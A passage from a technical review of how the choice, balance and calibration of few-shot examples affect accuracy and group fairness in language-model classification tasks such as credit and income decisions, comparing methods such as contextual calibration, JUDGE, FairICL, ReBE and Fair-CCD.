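| German credit | Mistral 7B | 0.62 → 0.57 | 0.82 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.92 |
| German credit | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.47 → 0.46 | 0.72 → 0.97 | 0.65 → 0.75 |
| Health insurance | Mistral 7B | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.93 | 0.26 → 0.83 |
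| Health insurance | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.93 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| New York income | Mistral 7B | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.86 → 0.99 | 0.89 → 0.59 |
| New York income | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.76 |

These are large improvements in selection rates, usually at a small loss of accuracy. They are somewhat overstated because the researchers used the same test-set selection rates to choose the pair and to evaluate it. On New York income, the selection rates became more equal but the error rates became less equal, which can happen when the groups' true base rates differ.

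#### Why the best mix is usually not the balanced one

Each prompt in this method contains people of only one sex, so the model can't learn a difference between men and women from it. The method relies on majority label bias, applied to each sex separately.

A simple model shows which ratios would cancel an existing bias. Let *e* be the evidence in an application, *b* the model's lean for the applicant's sex, *p* the share of positive examples in the prompt (below 1), and *s* the strength with which the model follows that share. Then

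$$\text{log-odds of approval} = e + b + s\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Writing *f* for women and *m* for men, a woman and a man with the same evidence get the same answer only if

$$\log\frac{p_f}{1-p_f} - \log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} = \frac{b_m - b_f}{s}$$

Suppose the model's lean favours men by 0.8, so that when a woman has a 50% chance of approval, a man with the same application has 69%. If both sexes get half positive examples, the 0.8 remains. If *s* is 0.5 and men's examples stay at one half, women's examples need to be 83% positive to cancel it. For a model that follows the examples half as strongly, the figure is 96%. Equal shares work only when the two leans are already equal. (Equal selection rates may require a different pair again, because the evidence can differ between the groups.)

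Choosing the ratios this way means deliberately treating the groups differently. A lender would need to know each applicant's sex, and the model would get different prompts for a man and a woman with identical applications. Anti-discrimination law may forbid this even when the lender is trying to close a gap. The lender would also have to choose the ratios again for each new model, because ratios that work for one model could favour women too much in another.

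### Mixed results from other tests

In *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2024) tested prompts whose examples were balanced across demographic groups but not across labels. They gave 12 models three tasks: identifying a person's occupation from a biography, judging the sentiment of tweets, and detecting toxic posts. They measured fairness by the largest gap in recall between groups. Each prompt had ten examples. In the "representative" biography prompts, five were about women and five about men.

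No method of choosing examples was best in every case. Four models performed well on all three tasks: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, Flan-UL2 and Llama-2-13B-chat. For these models, representative examples produced a smaller recall gap than random ones in only 5 of 12 comparisons. But the largest improvement narrowed the gap by about 10 percentage points, and no gap widened by more than 2.

Choosing examples from the test case's own group was one of the least successful strategies Aguirre and colleagues tested, although they had expected it to help. Restricting the choice further, to the most similar people in that group, often lowered performance sharply. Cherepanova and colleagues succeeded with similar people from the same group, probably in part because they also controlled the label ratio.

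Adding random examples made fairness worse about 60% of the time. On two of the three tasks, the models had smaller gaps on average with no examples than with any set of examples, but many of them were fair only because they performed poorly for every group. The same problem appears in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026). Without examples, small base models guessed at random on Adult and showed almost no racial gap. Examples made them more accurate, but a gap appeared with every model and every method of choosing the examples. A small gap without examples is therefore a poor benchmark unless the model can also do the task.

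#### Fully balanced and skewed prompts for GPT-3.5

Li, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness of ChatGPT*, compared a fully balanced set of four examples with several skewed ones. All the sets had two positive and two negative labels, which makes this a useful test of whether the group mix and the base rates matter once the labels are equal. GPT-3.5-turbo predicted students' reading scores, reoffending (COMPAS), credit risk (German credit) and heart disease. Calling the two groups in each dataset A and B, the demographic parity differences were:

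| Examples | Reading | COMPAS | German credit | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per combination of group and label | 0.016 | 0.315 | 0.031 | 0.167 |
| A negative, B positive | 0.026 | 0.258 | 0.061 | 0.155 |
| A positive, B negative | 0.080 | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.099 |
| A only | 0.074 | 0.273 | 0.009 | 0.159 |
| B only | 0.045 | 0.267 | 0.127 | 0.126 |

The fully balanced prompt had the smallest gap on reading scores but the largest on COMPAS and heart disease. Cherepanova and colleagues cite this study as showing that balanced selection doesn't reduce bias. This overstates the finding, because Li, Zhang and Zhang reported no clear trend and didn't test a prompt without examples for comparison. Each prompt also used only four randomly chosen people, so the differences between prompts may reflect which people were chosen. The heart disease test set had only about 90 patients, and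 on German credit the model did at best slightly better than guessing. The COMPAS result is harder to dismiss, since all five prompts left a gap of at least 0.25. The balance of the examples clearly wasn't the main cause of that gap.

### Why balanced examples can leave decisions unfair

#### The model may already be biased

Fully balancing the examples stops them from adding bias towards men, but doesn't remove bias the model already has. In Hu and colleagues' Adult test, GPT-3.5-turbo still had a demographic parity difference of 0.169 with fully balanced examples, equivalent to 43 decisions in a group of 256. The same share of men and women in that test set were high earners, so a real difference between the groups can't explain the gap.

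In *DecodingTrust* (2023) and in Xu and colleagues' skin-lesion test, gaps also remained when the examples had equal base rates. Sivakumar and colleagues found that bias from training largely persisted whatever the mix of examples.

#### Balance on one attribute can hide a skew in combinations

Someone can balance a prompt by sex and by race and still miss a pattern that involves both. Suppose a set of 16 loan examples has these approvals:

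| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Women | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Total | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 16 |

A set of 16 examples can be balanced by label and by group, with half of the men, women, white applicants and Black applicants approved, and still fit the rule "approve white men and Black women". Recasens and colleagues found that models can reproduce a pattern like this when they write new records. Hu and colleagues considered only one attribute at a time. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that improving fairness on one attribute could worsen it on others.

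Balancing every combination soon requires a long prompt. With two sexes, five racial categories, three age bands and two labels, covering each combination once takes 60 examples. Some combinations may be so rare that the available data contains no cases of them.

#### Examples with the same counts can have different content

The numbers can be perfectly even while the examples still imply a different standard for each group. In the invented set below, only income varies (in thousands of dollars):

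| | Approved | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30, 35 | 20, 25 |
| Women | 60, 65 | 40, 45 |

This set is fully balanced, but the examples suggest that a man needs about $27,500 and a woman about $52,500. A set like this can arise without anyone intending it. If loan officers used to demand more of women, drawing an equal number of cases from each combination in their files will preserve the double standard.

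One way to control for content is to use the same people twice. Li, Zhang and Zhang built a prompt from two real cases and two copies that differed only in group. Compared with their ordinary balanced prompt, it lowered the demographic parity difference on all four datasets, for example from 0.315 to 0.286 on COMPAS and from 0.167 to 0.103 on heart disease. But on heart disease, the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.037 to 0.226, though that figure is unreliable because there were so few patients.

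Other details can also reveal a person's group. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) compares two ways of choosing examples for models that learn from numerical examples in their context but aren't language models. One used equal numbers of people from each group, and the other used people whose group was hard to predict from the rest of their record. The second improved fairness more consistently across eight datasets, with little loss of accuracy. Language models may respond differently, but the result suggests that clues to a person's group in the examples can matter more than the number of people from each group.

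Balance may work better when the examples also resemble the new case. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) found smaller disparities between groups when the examples were both demographically balanced and similar to the patient.

#### The real base rate may not be one half

Equal numbers of positive and negative examples imply that half of all cases are positive. When a condition is much rarer than that, a model that follows this rate will make avoidable errors, as in the skin-lesion example.

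A wrong overall rate can also widen the gap between groups, even if the examples raise everyone's score by the same amount. Suppose a model would approve 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women. An equal mix of labels in the examples raises every score, and enough people cross the threshold that the model now approves 50 men and 25 women. The demographic parity difference has grown from 0.10 to 0.25. The ratio of the selection rates is still one half, so a study that reports only ratios would miss the change.

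Hu and colleagues' test sets couldn't reveal this problem because half the people in them had the positive label, as in the fully balanced prompts. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to test the three strategies again, along with five other prompt-based methods, on data with realistic proportions. On average, traditional methods for making ordinary classifiers fairer scored 48% to 60% better than these prompt-based methods on the fairness measures and were 11% more accurate.

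Equal base rates within groups can likewise cost accuracy when the groups' true rates differ, as they probably did for GPT-4 in DecodingTrust.

### When balancing is still worth doing

Balancing the examples is easy. It requires enough labelled cases to choose from, but no access to the model's weights and no extra computation. It also avoids the extreme mixes that do the clearest damage, such as a prompt with one label missing or one in which every man succeeds and every woman fails.

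Eight examples chosen at random will miss at least one of the four combinations of sex and label 38% of the time, even if all four are equally common in the data. If one combination is rare, such as high-earning women, random prompts will leave it out more often.

Some direct evidence also favours balancing. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the demographic parity difference was lower with fully balanced examples than with no examples in four of six comparisons. The biggest drop was on the credit data, where GPT-4-turbo's difference fell from 0.297 to 0.055 and its accuracy rose slightly. However, women-only examples lowered the difference about as much, so most of that benefit may come from having any reasonable examples. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), which tests models that simulate survey answers, reports that a change in the distribution of the examples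 lowered accuracy by 24.6 percentage points, and recommends using equal numbers of examples from each class.

For a loan prompt, the practical minimum is one approval and one denial from each group, with the same share of approvals in every group. That share doesn't have to be one half. A lender that doesn't record applicants' sex or race can control only the overall mix of approvals and denials, and can't check whether the approvals in its prompt went mostly to one group.

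## Do calibration and careful selection of examples work better than balancing?

Balancing evens out the labels and groups in a prompt without checking how the model responds to them. Calibration and example selection both use the model's output. Calibration keeps the prompt and rescales the label scores afterwards. Selection methods score or test many possible examples and keep those that should lead to better decisions.

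### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed the first of these corrections, contextual calibration, in 2021. It has three steps:

1. Keep the prompt and its examples, but put an input without content, such as "N/A", in place of the case to decide.
2. Record the probability that the model gives each label.
3. For each real case, divide every label's probability by the recorded one and choose the label with the highest result.

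$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{p(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)}$$

After one negative and one positive film review, GPT-3 labelled "N/A" as positive with a probability of 61.8%, leaving 38.2% for negative. Suppose it then gives a real review a 60% probability of being positive. Calibration divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for "N/A". This gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, calibration only moves the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%, and finding the new threshold requires no labelled data.

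To calibrate a model, Zhao and colleagues averaged its scores for "N/A", an empty input and a placeholder for a missing word. Calibration raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 44.7% to 63.2% when it sorted news stories into four topics with no examples in the prompt. The largest gain on any task was 30 percentage points.

The method assumes that an input without content should get the same probability for every label, which in effect assumes that the labels are equally common. In a clinic where a quarter of lesions are malignant, such an input should get a 25% probability of "malignant". A user who knows the real rates could multiply the calibrated probabilities by them, as in the base-rate correction described earlier. The "N/A" scores reflect the model's actual bias, unlike the label mix in the prompt.

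Contextual calibration also makes the same correction for everyone, so it may not close a gap between groups. Suppose a man and a woman submit the same application, and the model gives the man a 70% probability of approval and the woman 55%. With a threshold of 50%, both get the loan. If calibration moves the threshold to 61.8%, only the man does. The correction removes a general lean towards approval, but the gap between the two applicants now leads to different decisions.

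### Better estimates of the model's lean

"N/A" isn't always neutral. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with it pushed the model towards "positive" in sentiment tasks. Using "N/A" also can't reveal which labels a model associates with a subject. For example, GPT-J gave "hate" a 95% probability when shown random words from tweets. Their domain-context calibration therefore replaces "N/A" with random words from the unlabelled test cases. It builds 20 strings of these words, each as long as an average case, and divides the model's scores for a test case by its average scores for the strings. On the tweets, the calibrated model would choose "hate" only if the original probability was above about 95%.

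The table shows average macro-F1 on three tweet tasks (hate, irony and offensive language), chosen because this kind of bias was strong in them. All prompts had eight examples.

| Model | Uncalibrated | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |
| text-davinci-002, with task instructions | 64.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

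Over a wider set of 24 datasets, domain-context calibration improved GPT-J's average score by 20%.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Batch Calibration* that calibrating with "N/A" can mislead on tasks that ask whether one text follows from or answers another. If both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model has good reason to lean towards "yes". Calibration treats this as bias and pushes real cases towards "no". Random words can cause the same problem if they happen to be related.

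Batch calibration avoids artificial inputs. It averages the model's scores over a batch of *M* real cases and uses the average as the estimate of its lean:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_i, C)$$

This method requires no extra runs of the model, compared with 20 for each prompt in domain-context calibration. With one example in the prompt, it gave Google's PaLM 2 models higher average accuracy on 13 tasks than the earlier methods.

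The average contains more than bias, however. Suppose only 20% of the applicants in a batch would repay, and the model's probabilities are accurate and average 20%. Batch calibration would move the threshold down to 20% and approve someone with a 30% chance of repaying. The decision about one applicant would also depend on who else was in the batch. (A variant with one adjustable parameter fits the correction to labelled cases, with slight further gains.)

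#### Using the examples already in the prompt

Reif and Schwartz estimate the lean from the prompt's own examples. They can't just ask the model about an example that it can see, because it could copy the answer. Their leave-one-out calibration removes one example at a time and asks the model about it, using the remaining examples as the prompt. Writing *p*ⁱ for the resulting probabilities and *D*_ℓ for the results from examples labelled ℓ,

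$$p^i(y) = p(y \mid x^i, C_{-i}), \qquad \hat{p}(y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{\ell \in Y}\left(\frac{1}{|D_\ell|}\sum_{p^i \in D_\ell} p^i(y)\right)$$

Suppose a prompt has three approvals and one denial. Each example is removed in turn, and the model judges that applicant from the other three. It gives "approve" a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the approved applicants and 0.5 for the denied one. The average for the approved applicants is 0.8, and the mean of 0.8 and 0.5 is 0.65, so a new applicant is approved only if the model gives "approve" a probability above 0.65. A plain average over all four applicants would be 0.725, partly because most of them really were approved.

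The method has trouble with the most uneven prompts. When it removes the only denial, the remaining examples are all approvals, the kind of mix that distorts decisions most, so the 0.5 in this example may overstate the lean in the full prompt. If the prompt has no denials, the formula can't be used.

#### Prompts that change with every case

All these corrections are cheap when thousands of cases share one prompt. They become expensive when software retrieves new examples for each case, because the lean may change every time. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, predict it from how unexpected each example's label was to the model:

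$$\text{surprise}_j = -\log p(y_j \mid x_j, \text{earlier examples})$$

If the model gave "deny" a probability of 0.1 just before reading that label, the surprise is 2.3. If it gave 0.9, the surprise is 0.1. In four two-label tasks, Tan and colleagues added one example at a time to a fixed prompt and found that examples with more surprising labels shifted the model's bias further towards those labels.

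The method feeds the sequence of surprises into a small neural network, which outputs an adjustment for each label. The model computes the surprises while it reads the prompt, so each case needs only one run, whereas contextual calibration needs three extra runs for every new prompt. On eight datasets, the method raised average accuracy by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B. It requires labelled cases for training and learns their label mix instead of assuming that labels are equally common, which is an advantage if the training cases resemble the real ones.

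Tan and colleagues also noticed that these models tended to be biased against the most recent label, whereas GPT-3 favored it. A correction designed for an older model's recency bias could therefore make a newer model worse.

### A comparison on 279 tasks

Reif and Schwartz made the broadest comparison, testing ten models from 2023 with 7 to 40 billion parameters. They measured performance along with RSD, which compares accuracy across labels, and BiasScore, which measures how far the average probabilities are from an even split.

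Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all. It made both kinds of bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models and sometimes worse in base models. Domain-context calibration helped most when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed on instruction-tuned models given eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz suspect that these models' further training seldom included inputs like "N/A" or random words, so their response to such inputs poorly predicts how they respond to real ones.

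With 8 or 16 examples, leave-one-out calibration performed much better than both alternatives and was much less biased. With four, it was about as good as the better of the two. On some tasks, accuracy still differed substantially between labels.

They also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on 16 examples per task with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning gave the best performance and always lowered RSD, but it raised BiasScore. Leave-one-out calibration performed almost as well with far less computation, and did better on both bias measures.

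BiasScore can rise even when decisions become less one-sided. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 for every case. It gets every "yes" case right and every "no" case wrong, so its RSD is 1, but its BiasScore is only 0.02. Suppose that after fine-tuning it gives every answer a probability of 1, and is right for 90% of the "yes" cases and 80% of the "no" cases. Its RSD falls to 0.06, but its average probability of "yes" rises to 0.55 and its BiasScore to 0.05, even though it is clearly the better model to use.

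These results support estimating the model's lean from realistic inputs. They don't show that calibration works better than balancing, because calibration was compared with ordinary uncalibrated prompts, and Reif and Schwartz didn't test how much it adds once the labels are balanced.

### Choosing examples for accuracy

The choice of examples can matter as much as any correction. Reif and Schwartz gave the base version of Llama-2 7B five different sets of eight examples for each task. The best-performing set for each task gave an average F1 of 0.565 and an RSD of 0.38, while the worst gave 0.355 and 1.08. Picking the best set this way requires the answers to the test cases, so the difference shows what a perfect selector could achieve. Still, it suggests that choosing examples for performance also makes accuracy more equal between labels.

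Software often selects the examples most similar to the new case, which works badly when some classes have far more available cases than others. In *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the most common class had up to 100 times as many cases as the rarest, while the test sets had equal numbers of each class. When OPT-6.7B, a model from 2022, was given eight examples, its average accuracy over six selection methods fell from 56.4% with an even collection to 45.1% with the most uneven one.

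Taking the same number of examples from each class gave a worse result, 42.5%, even though it matched the label mix of the test. This is probably because when a class has only a few cases, even the most similar one may have little in common with the case to decide.

Gao and colleagues reweight the similarity scores instead:

$$\text{new score} = (w_y + \beta_y) \times \text{similarity}$$

The weight *w* is larger for rarer classes. The term β allows for the possibility that the few available examples of a rare class are not typical of it. The software searches for the β values that give the best accuracy on a small labelled set with equal numbers from each class. Suppose a common-class example has a similarity of 0.8 and a rare-class one 0.6, and their total weights are 1 and 1.5. Multiplying similarity by weight gives the rare example 0.9 and the common one 0.8, so the rare example ranks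 higher. A rare example with a similarity of 0.4 would score 0.6 and rank below the common one, whereas strict balancing might have included it anyway.

Reweighting raised accuracy from 45.1% to 50.8% with eight examples and from 46.7% to 52.2% with sixteen. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 73.2%. The test sets had equal numbers of each class, which favours any method that helps rare classes, but macro-F1 also rose from 32.1 to 36.7 on a naturally imbalanced collection of texts about emotions. The method does not take into account who the cases are about, so these results do not show whether it changes gaps between groups.

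#### Accurate examples with biased results

In 2026, Guo, Gao and colleagues, in *The Silent Amplifier*, compared four ways of choosing examples:

- at random
- by similarity to the new case
- by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to the model
- by a method that looks for examples that are both relevant and different from each other

The researchers tested open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly from 2021 to 2023. The models identified anger, fear, joy or sadness in sentences about people whose names or pronouns indicated their sex. For each emotion, the researchers compared each model's recall for men and women. The recall gap in the table is OPT-13B's largest difference across the four emotions.

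| Selection method | Average accuracy | Average recall gap | Worst recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Perplexity | 83% | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Similarity | 87% | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Relevance and variety | 89% | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The most accurate method had the smallest average gap, but its worst set of examples produced as much bias as the worst random set. A developer who uses a single prompt relies on one set, which may be more biased than the average suggests. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, replacing random examples with relevant and varied ones raised OPT-13B's accuracy from 87% to 89% but tripled the average gap in false positives from 0.05 to 0.15.

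Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with OPT-6.7B. Without examples, the model recognised sadness in 52% of the sentences about women and 68% of those about men. With one set of random examples, it recognised sadness in 88% of the sentences about women but only 42% of those about men. It mistook men's sadness for fear 54% of the time, compared with 8% for women.

This is the most extreme case in their results on this task, and the percentages suggest only about 25 sentences per sex and emotion. The small sample alone can't explain a difference of 46 points, but other draws would probably give much smaller differences. The same caution applies to their claim that examples amplify bias, which rests mainly on the worst result over several draws. The worst result tends to rise when prompts vary more, even if the average doesn't.

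### Choosing examples for fairness

#### Testing examples on a jury

If accurate examples can still produce biased decisions, a selector can include fairness in its objective. Halim, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Let The Jury Decide*, do this with a method called JUDGE. It builds one prompt for the whole task:

1. Set aside a "jury" of labelled cases, with equal numbers for each combination of group and label. Choose them to be as varied as possible.
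2. Reduce the remaining cases to a smaller, varied set of candidates.
3. Try each candidate as the only example in the prompt and let the model decide all the jury cases. Keep the candidate with the best score.
4. Try each remaining candidate together with the examples already chosen, and repeat until the prompt is full.

The score combines accuracy on the jury with the demographic parity difference, ΔDP:

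$$\text{score} = (1-\omega)\times\text{accuracy} - \omega\times\Delta\text{DP}$$

With ω = 0.5, JUDGE ranks a candidate that gives 76% accuracy and a gap of 0.05 (score 0.355) above one that gives 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.20 (score 0.30).

The search takes a lot of computation but is feasible. With 100 candidates, a jury of 100 and a prompt of five examples, the model has to make 49,000 decisions. Trying every possible set of five would mean testing about 75 million prompts.

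Halim and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, a newer set of US income records, and records of whether law students passed the bar exam. The table below shows the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, with five examples. Each cell gives the demographic parity difference, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Random examples | Balanced examples | JUDGE |
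|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.215 (74.5%) | 0.245 (70.8%) | 0.096 (77.1%) |
| COMPAS | 0.242 (63.7%) | 0.248 (65.2%) | 0.138 (64.9%) |
| Newer income records | 0.101 (72.7%) | 0.076 (72.8%) | 0.025 (73.9%) |
| Bar exam | 0.327 (86.5%) | 0.392 (83.1%) | 0.214 (88.2%) |

In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, JUDGE had a smaller demographic parity difference than both random and balanced examples, and higher accuracy than random examples.

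Examples balanced by group and label, as far as five examples allow, led to a larger (worse) demographic parity difference than random ones in 12 of the 16 tests. This may be partly because the balanced examples have the wrong overall base rate, which can widen the gap. On equalized odds, balanced examples did better than random ones in 9 of the 16 tests.

On a test set with the same shares of high earners as the Adult records (about 31% of men and 11% of women), a perfect model's selection rates for men and women would differ by 0.20, so JUDGE's difference of 0.096 may be too low. But JUDGE also lowered the equalized odds difference on Adult, from 0.132 to 0.062 for Qwen2.5-32B, so it did more than bring selection rates closer together.

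Building the set of examples gradually matters. When Halim and colleagues instead picked the examples that did best individually, Llama 3 8B showed much larger gaps on Adult and lower accuracy on COMPAS. An example's effect depends on the others in the prompt, which is another reason why counting examples isn't enough.

#### Learning what a fair example looks like

*Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (Bhaila, Van and colleagues, 2024) introduces FairICL, a method that scores examples. The method first creates artificial records that keep the link between occupation and income but remove the one between sex and income. It picks an income label at random, then fills in fields such as education and occupation one at a time, drawing each value from real records that match the values chosen so far. Finally, it assigns a random sex and sets related values, such as "husband"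 or "wife", to match.

Next, the method trains ten new input vectors on the combined real and artificial records to help a small model predict income. It then ranks the real records by the probability the model assigns to those vectors given each record. For every test case, it draws four examples from the top 100. The prompts can be used with a larger model, so only the small model's weights need to be accessible.

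The test set was taken from Adult and had 250 people for each combination of sex and income.

| Model | Examples | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Random | 69.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| | Balanced | 63.3% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Selected for accuracy only | 70.0% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| | FairICL | 68.5% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2 13B | Random | 76.0% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
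| | Balanced | 74.6% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| | Selected for accuracy only | 77.5% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| | FairICL | 75.7% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The "accuracy only" rows use the same selection procedure without the artificial records. For the smaller model, selecting examples this way doubled the gap compared with random examples and barely changed accuracy, which supports Guo and colleagues' warning. When Bhaila and colleagues instead made artificial records by choosing every field at random, the smaller model's gap in selection rates was only 0.01, but its accuracy fell to 58.6%.

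The average gaps near zero may understate the gaps in individual test splits, because the paper's definition allows both positive and negative gaps, which could partly cancel when averaged over the five splits. In Halim and colleagues' tests, FairICL had a smaller demographic parity difference than randomly chosen examples in 15 of 16 cases, but usually by less than 0.05.

### Changing the input vectors or the final scores

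#### ReBE

Guo and colleagues' own remedy, ReBE, adds trained vectors to the start of the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training minimises a combination of two losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{accuracy}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{bias}}$$

The second loss pulls together the model's internal representations of sentences that express the same emotion about people of different sexes, and pushes apart the representations of sentences that express different emotions about people of the same sex. The aim is to make the representation depend on the emotion rather than the person's sex.

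For OPT-6.7B, the results on the emotion task were:

| Examples | Accuracy | Average recall gap | Worst recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Balanced by sex | 80% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Random, with ReBE | 78% | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Relevant and varied | 87% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Relevant and varied, with ReBE | 87% | 0.12 | 0.25 |

ReBE lowered the gaps, but most of the improvement in the worst case was possible without it. Balancing random examples by sex did nearly as well, and choosing relevant and varied ones did better. The average gaps varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between draws, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 are weak evidence.

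A test with GPT-J shows why training also needs the accuracy loss. After training on the bias loss alone, the average recall gap was only 0.02, but accuracy was 26%, about the same as guessing at random among four emotions.

#### Fair-CCD

Fair-CCD, introduced by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fair-CCD*, dispenses with solved examples in the final prompt. For a decision about income, it runs the model four times on the same person: without an added sentence, with one that links women to high incomes, with one that links men to high incomes, and with a neutral one. It then combines the label scores ℓ, which are on a logarithmic scale:

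$$\ell_{\text{final}} = \ell_{\text{neutral}} + \alpha(\ell_{\text{women}} - \ell_{\text{men}}) + \beta(\ell_{\text{neutral}} - \ell_{\text{none}})$$

Suppose the log-odds of "high income" for one woman are −0.2 with no sentence, −0.3 with the neutral sentence, 0.3 with the sentence about women and −0.2 with the sentence about men. If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the combined log-odds are −0.3 + 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.08, so the prediction changes to "high income". Everyone gets the same four prompts, so the method narrows a gap only if the sentences affect men's and women's scores differently. The software sets α and β for each case based on how the sentences change the model's attention to sex or race and to the rest of the record.

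As printed, the formula's last term moves the answer further from the model's original one, although the paper describes the term as keeping the answer close to it. In the example, the neutral sentence lowered the log-odds by 0.1, and the last term lowers them by another 0.02.

The results on COMPAS are still good. Each cell gives the racial gap in selection rates, with accuracy in brackets. A negative gap means the other group was selected more often.

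| Model | No examples | JUDGE | Fair-CCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.369 (64.9%) | 0.270 (64.1%) | 0.253 (65.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.331 (65.3%) | 0.243 (65.0%) | 0.053 (70.9%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.315 (66.2%) | 0.213 (66.2%) | 0.169 (70.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.479 (58.1%) | −0.389 (56.0%) | 0.067 (68.7%) |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.534 (61.0%) | 0.211 (60.1%) | 0.111 (62.8%) |

Fair-CCD was the most accurate method for all five models and had the smallest gap in true positive rates. Hu and colleagues' clustering-based selection method had a smaller gap in selection rates for three models, but its accuracy was below 49% for two of those.

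JUDGE did much worse here than in its original tests. Halim and colleagues reported a demographic parity difference of 0.105 on COMPAS for Llama 3 8B. In this comparison, JUDGE reversed a large gap for Llama-3.1-8B and left it almost as large. The model versions differ, the prompts may too, and Liu and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing better. But if a change of model or prompt can undo the benefit, a lender can't rely on published results and has to test the selected examples on its own cases.

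### What each method requires

The last column compares accuracy with random examples for JUDGE and FairICL, and with the same set-up without the method for the others.

| Method | What it needs | What it corrects | Change in accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Label scores | Label skew | Large gains on GPT-3, losses on some instruction-tuned models |
| Domain-context calibration | Label scores, unlabelled cases | Label skew | Gains, but few for instruction-tuned models with many examples |
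| Batch calibration | Label scores for a batch of cases | Label skew | Gains when labels are about equally common |
| Leave-one-out calibration | Label scores, at least one example per label | Label skew | Clear gains with 8 or more examples |
| Surprise Calibration | Label scores, labelled training cases | Label skew | +3.5 to +4.6 points |
| Reweighting | A labelled collection with some cases of every class | Label skew | About +5.5 points for OPT-6.7B with the most uneven collection |
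| JUDGE | Labels and group data, many test runs | Group gaps | Higher in all 16 original tests |
| FairICL | Labels and group data, weights of a small model | Group gaps | −0.3 to −1.4 points |
| ReBE | Labels and group data, the model's weights | Group gaps | −2.7 to +15 points |
| Fair-CCD | Label scores and attention, a known direction of bias | Group gaps | +0.3 to +10.6 points |

When the label mix is skewed and the model provides scores, leave-one-out calibration is the most practical choice because it needs only the prompt. For reducing a gap between groups, the direct comparisons favour JUDGE or FairICL over balancing, although most of them use small models and the same few datasets.

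Many commercial models don't provide label scores, and almost none give access to their weights or attention. JUDGE and reweighting need only the model's answers, and FairICL can choose its examples with a separate open model. JUDGE and FairICL also use group data only to build the prompt, so unlike the method that sets separate label ratios for women and men, they don't require a lender to know an applicant's sex when making a decision.
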